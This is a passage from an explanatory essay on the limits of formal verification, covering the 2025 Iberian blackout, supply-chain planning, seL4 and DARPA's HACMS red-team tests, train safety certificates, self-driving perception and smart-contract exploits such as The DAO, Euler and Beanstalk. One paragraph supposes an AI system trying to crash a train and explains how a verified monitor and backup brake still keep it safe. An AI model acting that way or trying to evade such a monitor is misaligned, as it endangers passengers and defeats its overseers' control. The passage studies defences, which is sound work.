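At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, puts the number of people affected at nearly 60 million. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The slides of the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describe this as the first blackout of its kind, caused by voltage that was too high. The panel found no single cause.

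Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that its usual calculations for the day of the blackout assumed that all generators would follow the rules on controlling voltage. The grid was within its voltage and frequency limits until 12:03. But according to the operator, the generators responsible for voltage control absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. As the voltage rose, power stations disconnected, some of them before it had reached the level at which they were allowed to. That removed more of the equipment holding the voltage down, so it rose faster.

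Red Eléctrica drew up the schedule, so it had an interest in this account. A Spanish government committee was more critical and concluded that too little voltage control was available, Modern Power Systems reports. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten power stations to provide it. Balkan Green Energy News adds that one of the ten broke down the afternoon before and that Red Eléctrica did not replace it in time, which left fewer such stations running than on any other day that year. Some of the running stations also produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it. The grid was therefore not running the schedule that Red Eléctrica had calculated, so the blackout isn't a clear example of a sound schedule failing because of something it left out.

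It is better evidence of a model gap. The calculations assumed that generators would obey the rules, and some did not. A sound over-approximation would have allowed for this, for example by assuming that any two of the ten stations might contribute nothing and scheduling enough others to compensate. The extra stations would have cost money every day, even when all the generators complied.

The rules for generators also had a gap. According to ENTSO-E, conventional power stations had to keep their reactive power in line with a reference at least 75% of the time, but no rule specified how they should respond to fast changes. A station could therefore meet the 75% requirement without helping during a fast change. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the full blackout 32 seconds later, at 12:33:29. Many wind and solar plants kept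 their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further.

The clearest omission was in the criteria for reporting incidents. A section of the panel's report, reposted as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), explains that high voltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain, voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds before the grid collapsed, so there was formally no overvoltage violation, even though overvoltage caused the blackout. The criterion didn't cause the failure, since it is used to classify incidents afterwards, and the event still qualified as a blackout. But an alarm based on that criterion alone would not have gone off.

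### What supply-chain planners don't write down

Pharmaceutical supply chains have many constraints that are easy to state. A vaccine may have to stay between 2°C and 8°C, and a customer may refuse stock with less than six months of shelf life left. Regulators may approve a medicine from one factory but not the same medicine from another. A program can check a shipping plan against thousands of such rules. Medicines that get too warm or too cold cause global losses of more than $35 billion a year, according to one industry estimate.

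In 2025 a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 supply-chain professionals at over 40 companies, mostly in biopharmaceuticals, about how they make decisions. The interviews were part of SAILS, an ARIA-funded project exploring whether AI systems with mathematical guarantees could manage supply chains. (ARIA has since dropped its planned second round of funding for such applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.) HASH is developing software for this purpose, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but it describes the obstacles frankly in *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*.

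Much of what planners do is not written down. Companies have large planning systems, but people connect them with spreadsheets and settle conflicts in meetings. They mostly keep in their heads how they weighed one risk against another or decided that a rule could bend. Planners also correct their software's figures by hand. They may know that the software always overestimates demand in a certain country, that sales figures from the COVID years are misleading, or that nobody has entered an upcoming tariff. A certificate based on the uncorrected figures would be valid, but the planners would know that its assumptions were false.

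Planners were also reluctant to rely on recommendations they couldn't trace. Even when an AI system had a low error rate, they often repeated its analysis by hand, so the system added to their work. A certificate could remove some of this duplication, provided planners trusted the model behind it. Some companies were working towards supply chains that run largely by themselves, but many interviewees did not want full automation soon and preferred to approve or change decisions before they took effect.

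The data may be missing too. Some factory machines keep their records only locally, and suppliers may refuse to share theirs for commercial reasons. This matters because a sensible decision at one site can cause shortages several steps down the supply chain, as the research lab Ink & Switch points out in a notebook on modelling supply chains. A model that covers only the company's own operations can't show those effects.

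HASH also drafted safety requirements for several possible uses, some much closer than others to something a program could check. For refrigerated shipments, one requirement is that the system never deliver a product that got too warm and has failed its assessment or still needs one. This is a safety property that a program could check from the temperature log and the quality records. Another requirement is that the system meet overall business and patient needs when it redirects stock. Someone would have to rank the patients before a program could check that. For decisions about building factories five to ten years ahead, HASH expects only probability estimates under various assumptions.

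One of the requirements for those long-range decisions is missing the word "not", so it literally calls for significant investment in supply that nobody needs. Any human reader will see what HASH meant, but a checker would enforce the sentence as written. Vocabulary also caused trouble during the project. In an interview with ARIA (2026), HASH's team said it could take a while to discover that two people using the word "model" or "specification" meant completely different things.

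HASH found that written knowledge was scarcest for responding to disruptions and allocating supply. Companies keep few records of how they made such decisions or why, so there is little to build a specification from. For its first trials, HASH has chosen tasks where the reasoning behind decisions is clearer.

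## Controlling machines, and the software that runs them

Supply-chain planners have to work out what they know before anyone can model it. Programmers already have an exact description of the possible states and actions, because a computer's memory holds a definite pattern of bits and each instruction changes that pattern by fixed rules. Trains, cars and helicopters are harder to specify, because their software has to measure or estimate the state of the machine and its surroundings.

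### What the seL4 proof covers

A microkernel is the core of an operating system. It shares out memory and processor time and carries messages between programs, so a fault in it can bring down everything else. The best-known verified microkernel is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of C. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts seL4's correctness proof at about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more.

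The main theorem, functional correctness, states that the specification allows everything the code can do. The kernel's developers describe further theorems, about isolation, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. An access policy lists which programs may read, change or send messages to which others. These theorems state that no program can gain more access than the policy grants, change data that the policy protects, or learn another program's secrets through the channels that the proof covers.

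Those channels don't include timing, so the proof doesn't rule out a program inferring a secret from how long another one takes to do something. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as modelled and that the system is configured correctly. On one family of processors, it extends to the machine code, so an error in the compiler (the program that translates C into machine code) can't invalidate it there.

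CompCert, a C compiler, shows that verified software can still have bugs outside the scope of its proof. A tool that tests compilers on random programs found 325 bugs in C compilers, including a few in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues report that CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in the hardware model. The tool found none in the verified middle part, where all the other compilers had some.

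CompCert took only three person-years, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that one reason is its short specification. A compiler is correct if the machine code behaves as the original program does. A microkernel's correctness can't be stated so briefly, so its specification has to describe each of its services in detail.

### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether formal methods could keep hackers out of vehicles. It hired professional testers, known as the Red Team, and gave them the source code and six weeks to break in. They took over a small quadcopter in flight. They also found they could crash Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, or send it wherever they liked.

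The programme's engineers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025). They proved that the new software never uses memory it shouldn't and that it ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. They also proved a liveness property, that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter. An enemy could still jam the radio to stop messages from reaching it.

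The engineers could not replace everything on the helicopter, so they used seL4 to divide its mission computer into compartments. One ran the camera software on ordinary Linux, and another held the critical code, including the link to the ground station. The Red Team received full administrator rights over the Linux compartment, as if it had already hacked the camera. After another six weeks, the team had not broken out of that compartment or disrupted the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew its course autonomously while malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked it. DARPA says two test pilots were on board.

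However, an isolated camera can still send false data. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera can lock on to a spot on the ground, and the helicopter will then circle it. A hijacked camera could report the wrong spot. The isolation theorems would not prevent this because the policy allows the camera to send coordinates. The mission software therefore checks the data it receives. The engineers also added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a set area.

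Most of these reports come from people who funded or built the system. Outsiders have tested the quadcopter at least once, in 2021, when DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack it. They failed, according to Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team. Failed attacks do not prove that a system is secure, though, and the kernel's developers acknowledge that the argument from their theorems to the security of the whole aircraft is still informal.

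### Secure against whom?

A proof can show that seL4 does what its specification says, because both the code and the specification are mathematical objects. But the claim "the helicopter is secure" means that no attacker can make something bad happen, so proving it requires a list of bad outcomes and a description of what attackers can do.

HACMS supplied both. Its attacker knew everything about the design but could not touch the vehicle, and the hardware had no faults. For the mission computer, "secure" became four properties:

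- Only authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
- Nobody obtains the encryption keys.
- The flight computer receives no other messages.
- Untrusted software, such as the camera's, cannot influence the flight.

Engineers can prove statements like these, given a description of each component. But the description of the attacker can be too narrow. The programme first assumed an attacker who can't touch the vehicle, and later added threats that don't fit that assumption, such as a disloyal mechanic and a camera that arrives from the factory with malware on it.

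Research on car hacking suggests how hard it is to list every way an attacker could get into a car's software. In 2010 the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that anyone who plugged a device into a car's diagnostic port could replace the software throughout the car. That attack required access to the inside of the car, where a person can do plenty of damage anyway. A year later they did it without touching the car, in four ways. One was a music file that played normally on a PC but took control of the car when its CD player read the disc. A proof that assumed attackers could enter only by radio would have remained valid, but the car would still have been open to attack through the CD player.

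### Stating what the user wants

AI systems now write large amounts of code, often for people who never read it. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the main obstacle to making this code reliable is stating what the user wants. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a typical AI system writes a program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number. A user who wanted to drop every number that appears more than once would expect [1, 3, 4]. Each result is correct under a different specification, and only the user knows which specification they intended.

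AI systems can draft specifications too, but somebody has to check the drafts. Lahiri discusses a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, just as a blank rota satisfied most of the depot manager's conditions. An automated test caught the mistake by altering correct answers and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The test needs some correct answers to start from, which the user has to supply.

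One remedy is to ask the user about cases where the request is ambiguous. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Lahiri notes that it is unclear what a specification would look like for some real software, such as a machine-learning pipeline. Misunderstandings do more harm when nobody can reverse the result, as with contracts that run as code.

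Proof can also be a bottleneck. For seL4, the proof took more than five times as long as designing and writing the kernel. Lahiri's argument that specification is the bottleneck is therefore strongest if AI systems make proofs much easier to produce. He cites early signs of this, such as AI-assisted proofs for nearly all the functions in 11 modules of data structures. Even with easier proofs, someone would still have to decide which duplicates a program should remove.

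### Proving that a train will stop

Moving machines need a different kind of proof, because their speed and position change continuously. The usual tool is a barrier certificate, which Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, define as a function that separates the unsafe states from all the states the system can reach. In one common form, it is a function h that meets three conditions:

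1. h is zero or more in every state where the system may start.
2. h is negative in every unsafe state.
3. No motion that the world model allows can take h from zero or more to below zero.

The system then starts on the safe side of zero and can never cross. Lamport's proofs about programs use the same reasoning.

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s when its driver sees a red signal. The driver takes 1 second to react, and the brakes then slow the train by at least 1 m/s every second. During the reaction the train covers 20 m. Braking from speed v at a rate b takes a distance of v²/2b, which here is at most 400/2 = 200 m. The train therefore stops within 220 m.

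To turn this into a certificate, let d be the distance to the signal and r the reaction time still to come, and define

h = d − vr − v²/2b

This is the distance that would be left over after stopping. If the train is 220 m away when the driver sees the signal, h = 220 − 20 − 200 = 0, so condition 1 holds. If the train has passed the signal, d is negative, and so is h, since the other two terms can only reduce it. That gives condition 2. While the driver is reacting, d falls by v metres per second and vr falls at the same rate, so h stays constant. While the train brakes at an actual rate a, h changes at a rate of

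−v + va/b = v(a/b − 1)

This is zero or more as long as a is at least b, so condition 3 holds too. A checker can confirm all of this without simulating any journeys.

Suppose wet leaves on the track limit braking to 0.5 m/s². With a = 0.5 and b = 1, h falls at half the train's speed and drops below zero. The train needs 20 + 400 = 420 m to stop, and if it has only 220 m, it passes the signal at about 14 m/s. This is a model gap, since the proof assumed stronger braking than the train had. The engineer can redo the proof with b = 0.5, which is valid on both wet and dry track. But drivers must see the signal, or a warning of it, 200 m earlier, and the railway may have to run fewer trains.

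### Signals and points

Railways also use formal methods to decide when a signal may turn green. An interlocking is the system that controls signals and points (the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another). *Why does it fail?* (2026) describes a method for verifying that an interlocking shows green only when it is safe to proceed. Engineers write the rule once, in general terms, and combine it with a description of a particular track layout and a model of the actual interlocking.

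A simplified rule might require that, whenever a signal is green, the track up to the next signal is empty, its points are in the right position and no other train has permission to enter. Railway signalling suits formal methods well because a section of track is either occupied or not, and trains can't leave the rails to avoid each other. A small station with ten sections, five sets of points and eight signals has 2²³ states, or about 8.4 million, if each item can be in one of two conditions. A computer can test the rule in all of them. The rule is only a safety property, which permanently red signals would satisfy, so the specification must also require that trains are eventually allowed to move.

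The method has been used to control real trains in a field demonstration of ETCS, the European train control system. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) reports that a computer ran the formal model itself and responded to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 seconds. The paper is mainly about tools that check data on trackside equipment against formal rules. These checks matter because a proof based on the wrong layout does not apply to the actual railway. Similar methods work for industrial equipment. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how CERN verified control programs for a safety-critical installation at GSI, a German particle accelerator.

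### Certificates for controllers that learn

The formula for the train was easy to find because braking is simple. For a walking robot or a drone in wind, engineers increasingly train one neural network to control the machine and another to serve as the barrier function h. Training tests the conditions on a finite sample of states, but a certificate has to satisfy them in every state. A separate program therefore searches for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, training resumes with that state included, and if it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the two steps by training on whole regions of states at once, so that zero training error proves the certificate valid.

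*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) notes that several earlier projects trained neural networks to act as certificates for groups of robots but relied on experiments instead of proving the certificates correct.

Verification quickly gets harder as the number of state variables grows. If the verifier divides the range of each variable into ten parts, five variables give 100,000 cells to check, and twenty give 10²⁰. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the number of variables and the size of the network as the two main limits. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents certificates for examples with three to five variables as progress over an earlier method, which failed on them.

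*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) produced certificates for much larger systems, a traffic network with 1,000 variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. It restricted the problem to monotone systems, in which raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. In a monotone traffic model, for example, adding cars to one road never leads to fewer cars on another. The method also requires that if a certain level of congestion counts as unsafe, anything more congested does too. The verifier can then check only the most congested corner of each cell instead of its whole interior, and with a suitable division into cells, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

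Many machines are not monotone. Steering further left, for example, may put a car further right a moment later if it skids. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so the method may extend to these machines too. The method also learns how the system behaves by querying a simulator, so any error in the simulator carries over to the certificate.

### Handing over to a backup

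It is often easier to supervise the neural network than to verify it. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an advanced controller runs the machine while a monitor checks the machine's state. If the machine gets close to a state from which it could no longer be kept safe, the monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that this backup only has to keep the machine safe and doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job.

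Suppose an AI system drives the train and the backup is the emergency brake, with the same 1-second delay and 1 m/s² of braking as before. The monitor runs every tenth of a second, so it has to take over before the train is 220 m from a red signal, because the train will be about 2 m closer by the next check. If the AI system can also accelerate by up to 0.5 m/s², the train may be going at 20.05 m/s by then and need 221 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over at about 223 m. The proof covers the monitor, the brakes and the arithmetic, and it holds even if the AI system is trying to crash the train.

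This is the gatekeeper idea applied many times a second. For machines with no simple stopping formula, the monitor can simulate what would happen if the backup took over now, and let the AI system continue only if the simulation ends safely. But not every machine has a safe backup. A train can stop almost anywhere, but a helicopter has to keep flying until it can land, and switching off a power grid causes the blackout its operators are trying to prevent. Machines can also interfere with each other. A car that brakes hard to protect its own passengers may cause the car behind to hit it, so a safe backup in each car does not guarantee safe traffic. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) calls this a substantially harder problem.

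### What counts as a pedestrian

The train's monitor needs to know d, the distance to the signal. Research on certificates tends to assume that such measurements are available. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that almost all the studies in one of its sections assume every state variable can be measured directly. That is reasonable for a train, since signals don't move, but a car has to work out from camera images whether someone is in the road.

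*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) expresses one safety requirement as a minimum distance between the car and each pedestrian. If p is the car's position and pᵢ is the position of pedestrian i, the requirement is ‖p − pᵢ‖ ≥ d_min. A program can check this instantly if it is given the positions. But it also has to identify the pedestrians in an image, and nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian.

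A formal definition of a pedestrian would have to classify every possible camera image as showing one or not. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values, a number with more than four million digits. The definition would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van and a man carrying a mattress, but exclude a woman on a bus-stop poster. People can usually tell the difference, but they can't write down the rule they use. Developers use labelled photographs instead, which give the right answer only for those photographs. A better neural network may make fewer mistakes, but developers still have no specification against which to prove it correct.

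Mistakes of this kind have contributed to deaths. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) quotes a finding about a fatal crash in which a self-driving car's software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and also changed its prediction of where the person was heading. A rule about keeping away from pedestrians would not have applied under any of those labels.

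One way around the problem is to avoid the word "pedestrian" and require that the whole car not hit any object. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) takes this approach to automatic emergency braking, dividing the task among three components that supervise safety, predict the distance to an obstacle and control the vehicle's response. Each component has a contract stating what it guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. The predictor, for instance, subtracts the distance the car will cover in the next second, so an obstacle 15 m ahead of a car moving at 10 m/s will be 5 m away. This arithmetic is exact, but it applies only to obstacles the car has detected.

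A perception contract accounts for measurement errors. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), it gives a range of possible outputs for each true state. The range includes everything the perception system would report in a stated set of environments, and possibly more. For example, if a train needs 220 m to stop and its sensor can be wrong by up to 10 m, the train has to start braking when the sensor reads 230 m. Researchers have used such contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. But a range based on clear days may be wrong in fog, and a range of a few metres doesn't cover cases where the system fails to detect a person at all.

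Even a car with perfect perception could not know what pedestrians will do next. A car travelling at 10 m/s, with a half-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², needs 15 m to stop, so it could not stop in time if someone less than 15 m ahead stepped off the pavement into its path. A world model that assumed any pedestrian might do this at any moment would be a sound over-approximation, but the car could never drive past anyone at that speed. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* instead lets designers accept a small risk, ε, that the car will break the safety requirement. Someone has to choose ε, and pedestrians may want a smaller value than passengers in a hurry.

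## Smart contracts: agreements written as code

A smart contract is a financial agreement written as a program. The program handles only digital money, so it has an exact record of everything it deals with, whereas a car's software has to work out what is in the road from camera images. Smart contracts run on a blockchain, a shared record of accounts that many computers keep and update by the same rules. Ethereum is the main blockchain for smart contracts, and its currency is ether. People send a contract instructions, and the computers on the network all work out the result from the program, so neither party has to rely on the other to pay. Smart contracts control more than $100 billion, according to *Solvent* (2024), which describes a tool for verifying them.

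Smart contracts look like the best case for formal specification. A contract's state is a list of numbers, such as how many tokens (units of a digital asset) each account owns. The possible actions are the functions in the program, and published rules fix the effect of each one. If Dana sells Eli some tokens for 100 ether, a contract can swap the two in a single step or do nothing, which leaves hardly any room for a gap between the model and reality. If she sells him a bicycle, the contract can hold his money, but someone has to report whether the bicycle arrived.

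If a smart contract's code is the whole agreement, there is no separate specification to check it against, and whatever the code does is correct. Anyone who verifies a smart contract therefore assumes that the parties agreed to something besides the code.

### What people prove about contracts

The standard property of a token contract is that the balances of all accounts add up to the total supply. *Safety Verification of Declarative Smart Contracts* (2022) uses this property as a benchmark for several types of token. The proof works like Lamport's for the message buffer, with the contract's functions as the steps. Suppose one account has 10 tokens, another has 5, and the first sends 3 to the second. The contract sets the balances to 7 and 8, so the total is still 15. A transfer of n tokens changes the total by −n + n = 0.

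A proof is useful even for something this simple, because a careless programmer might have the contract calculate both new balances before storing either. If an account with 10 tokens then sends 3 to itself, the contract calculates 10 − 3 = 7 for the sender and 10 + 3 = 13 for the recipient. It stores 7, then overwrites it with 13, which creates three new tokens. A proof has to cover this case even if no tester thinks of it.

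*solc-verify* (2019) describes a tool that automates such proofs for contracts in Solidity, the main programming language on Ethereum. The tool turns the properties into logical conditions and passes them to a solver, which tries to prove each condition or find values that break it. It verifies a contract in parts, so a long contract doesn't need one large proof.

A verifier that checks one step at a time can fail to prove a property that is true. Suppose ten members may each vote once, the contract marks those who have voted, and we want to prove that it never counts more than ten votes. The contract can never reach a state with ten votes counted and one member still unmarked, but the verifier doesn't rule that state out. The property holds there, but one more vote would break it, so the proof fails. The solution is to prove the stronger property that the number of votes always equals the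 number of marked members. Every vote preserves this, and it implies that there are never more than ten votes. *Safety Verification of Declarative Smart Contracts* reports that its voting and auction examples needed this extra step, which its tool carries out automatically.

Two other common properties are solvency and access rights. Solvency means that a contract can cover what it owes, which for a lender requires each borrower's collateral to be worth more than the debt. Access rights determine who may do what, such as allowing only a named account to change the fees. But a contract that refused every withdrawal could satisfy all these properties while trapping everyone's money. *Solvent* therefore checks liquidity, which roughly means that users can always withdraw what they are owed. According to the paper, industrial tools for Solidity couldn't yet verify such properties in general.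 *Smart Contracts Formal Verification* (2025), a research review, describes methods that also cover fairness and timing.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. It raised about $150 million worth of ether in the spring of 2016, and members who disliked its plans could leave with their share. When a member left, the contract sent the ether before reducing the member's balance. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which runs when the money arrives. In June 2016 an attacker used such a program to request the same money again before the contract updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth some $60 million at the time.

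The code clearly didn't do what it was meant to do, since there is no point in recording a member's balance if the member can withdraw more than that. The rule "nobody withdraws more than their balance" is easy to state formally. An attempt to prove that the code followed it would have failed at the line where the contract handed control to another program before updating its records. The fix is to update the balance before paying.

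### Properties that nobody wrote down

Euler was a lending service that ran on smart contracts. If a customer's debts exceeded their collateral, other people could take over the debts and receive the collateral at a discount. In March 2023 an attacker drained about $197 million from Euler. Jon Stephens, who runs the auditing firm Veridise, explains that every function that moved customers' funds checked whether the account was still solvent, except one added in a later upgrade, which let customers donate collateral to Euler's reserves.

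Suppose an account has collateral worth 120 and debts of 100. If its owner donates 40 of the collateral, only 80 is left to cover the debts. An honest customer would have no reason to do this, which may be why nobody thought to prevent it. The attacker made one account insolvent this way and used another to buy its collateral cheaply, leaving Euler with the loss.

Euler had six auditors, according to Rekt's *Euler Finance*. CryptoPotato reports that one of them, Omniscia, said the donation feature was outside the scope of its audits and that another firm had reviewed it. Euler's developers evidently knew that solvency mattered, since they had put the solvency check in all the other functions, but they relied on remembering to add it each time. If they had stated once, for the whole contract, that no customer can make their own account insolvent, a verifier would have checked the new function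 against that property too.

Balancer, a service for exchanging tokens, had a subtler problem with rounding. In November 2025 attackers exploited it to take more than $125 million from Balancer and several projects based on its code, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered, according to BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026). Smart contracts count in whole units. If a trader takes out tokens worth 9.45 units and the program rounds this down to 9 before working out the price, the trader pays about 5% too little. On a trade of 9 billion units, the same rounding would cost the pool less than one unit. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that a comment in the code described the error as "expected to be minimal". It was minimal in ordinary trades, but the attackers found trades in which it was significant.

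Developers already had a rule of thumb that rounding must favour the service over the trader. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) concludes that this rule no longer catches every case, and that developers need to document and test their invariants, the properties that should hold at all times. Rounding down protects the pool when the program calculates what it owes a trader, but can hurt the pool when the program calculates what the trader owes. A more useful property would be that no series of trades can reduce the value behind each share in the pool. A verifier would have to prove this for small amounts as well as large ones.

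According to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), the security firm OpenZeppelin had audited versions of Balancer's code that predated the flaw. An audit report can stay on a company's website for years after the code has changed. Proofs have an advantage here because each one applies to one exact version of a program, so a checker can reject it as soon as someone changes the code.

### Trusting an outside price

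A lending contract needs the price of its collateral, which it often gets from an exchange. Many blockchain exchanges are pools of two tokens, A and B, where a trade may change the amounts x and y but not their product, ignoring fees. The pool's quoted price for one A is y/x units of B.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 A and 1,000,000 B. Its price is 1,000 B per A, and the product of the two amounts is 1,000,000,000. A trader then adds 1,000,000 B. The pool now holds 2,000,000 B, so it must keep 500 A to preserve the product, and the trader receives the other 500. The new price is 2,000,000/500 = 4,000 B per A, although only the pool's holdings have changed.

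Suppose a lender uses this quote to value collateral and lends up to half that value. A borrower with 100 A could previously borrow 50,000 B. At the new quote, the collateral appears to be worth 400,000 B, so the lender will lend up to 200,000 B. On other exchanges, 100 A is still worth only 100,000 B. If the borrower doesn't repay, the lender loses about 100,000 B.

A verifier could have proved that both programs were correct. The pool kept its product constant, and the lender never lent more than half the quoted value. The error was in the world model's assumption that the quote was close to what the lender would get if it had to sell the collateral.

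Lenders can reduce the risk by averaging the price over time. If the quote is 4,000 for 12 seconds and 1,000 for the rest of half an hour, the average is only 1,020. But an average reacts slowly when the price really falls. If A drops from 1,000 to 500 and stays there for 15 minutes, the half-hour average is still 750, and the lender overvalues the collateral by 50%. No loan would be safe under a world model that allowed any price movement, so the lender has to assume some limit on how fast prices can move.

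Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on another blockchain, lost about $110 million to this kind of price manipulation in October 2022. Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's token, then used his inflated holdings as collateral to borrow other customers' money.

### A borrowed majority

Beanstalk issued a digital currency that was meant to stay worth $1. People who deposited tokens received votes in proportion to their deposits, and a large enough majority could pass an emergency proposal after 24 hours. In April 2022 someone submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to themselves, waited a day, and used borrowed money to get enough votes to pass it.

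The money came from flash loans, which the borrower has to repay within a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender can offer huge sums to strangers. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reports that the attacker borrowed about $350 million in one currency alone. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

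The attack broke none of the voting rules in the code. A verifier could have confirmed that only a proposal with enough votes can move the funds. But Beanstalk tied votes to deposits to give control to people who would suffer if it failed, and someone who owns the tokens for a few seconds has nothing to lose. Beanstalk's leaders acknowledged in their summary of the attack, quoted by Cryptonewz (2022), that their vote counting had no protection against flash loans. Omniscia, which had also audited Beanstalk, said the code in use differed from the code it had audited, but the developers disputed its account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

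One solution is to count only tokens that were in the contract before the proposal appeared. A program can enforce that rule easily, and it would have stopped this attack. The rule wouldn't stop a rich investor from buying a majority, waiting a month and then voting to take everyone else's money. Ordinary companies face the same danger, and English law lets a court step in when a majority treats the other shareholders unfairly. "Unfairly", like the depot manager's "fairly", has no exact meaning that a program could check.

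### Is the code the agreement?

Some people think all these losses were legitimate. They hold that "code is law": a contract's users agree to whatever the program does, so someone who finds a profitable flaw is entitled to the profit. Developers' own writing gives this view some support. The DAO's terms, for example, said that its code prevailed over any description of it in words.

Most Ethereum users rejected this view in the case of The DAO. The contract's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, while people argued about what to do. In July 2016 most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused, because they thought a blockchain was worth little if its users could vote to undo a transaction. They continued the original record under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker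 kept the ether.

Both sides had a point, because the reversal matched what investors thought they had agreed to but also showed that automatic execution depends on people continuing to run the software. Such reversals still happen on smaller blockchains. After the Balancer attack, Berachain changed its software and recovered $12.8 million, AMBCrypto reports.

Courts have had to decide what users of such software promise each other. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation over Mango Markets. A year later Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the convictions on the commodities charges and acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge found no evidence that users who pressed "borrow" had promised to repay, since Mango had no terms of service and the button could just as well have been labelled "access collateral". He also found that Eisenberg had not lied about his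 collateral, because the platform measured its value automatically.

Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they had repaid. They also point out that people controlled the program and could pause it, as they did after the attack. So the parties disagree about whether the code alone defines the deal, or whether the guide and the ordinary meaning of words like "borrow" also count.

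The acquittal still stood in November 2026, when another New York judge, Jessica Clarke, relied on it to acquit brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, whose trial had ended with a hung jury. They had made $25 million by tricking automated traders on Ethereum. Part of the case concerned the brothers' signature on an invalid block of transactions. Ethereum penalises signing such a block. When Clarke asked at an earlier hearing whether the penalty worked like a rule, the defence called it only a "disincentive", according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. Clarke found that prosecutors hadn't shown that the signature was a promise to publish a valid block, since it could also have been a commitment to publish the block or pay the penalty. A program can penalise an action without settling whether people are allowed to do it.

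These rulings are narrower than the claim that "code is law". Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that wire fraud requires a false statement about something important, and that in Clarke's view frustrating the "spirit" of a system isn't enough. That leaves open whether the conduct breaks another law or allows the victims to sue. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that Subramanian judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and considered Mango's own rules irrelevant to them.

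### How much formal checking could have saved

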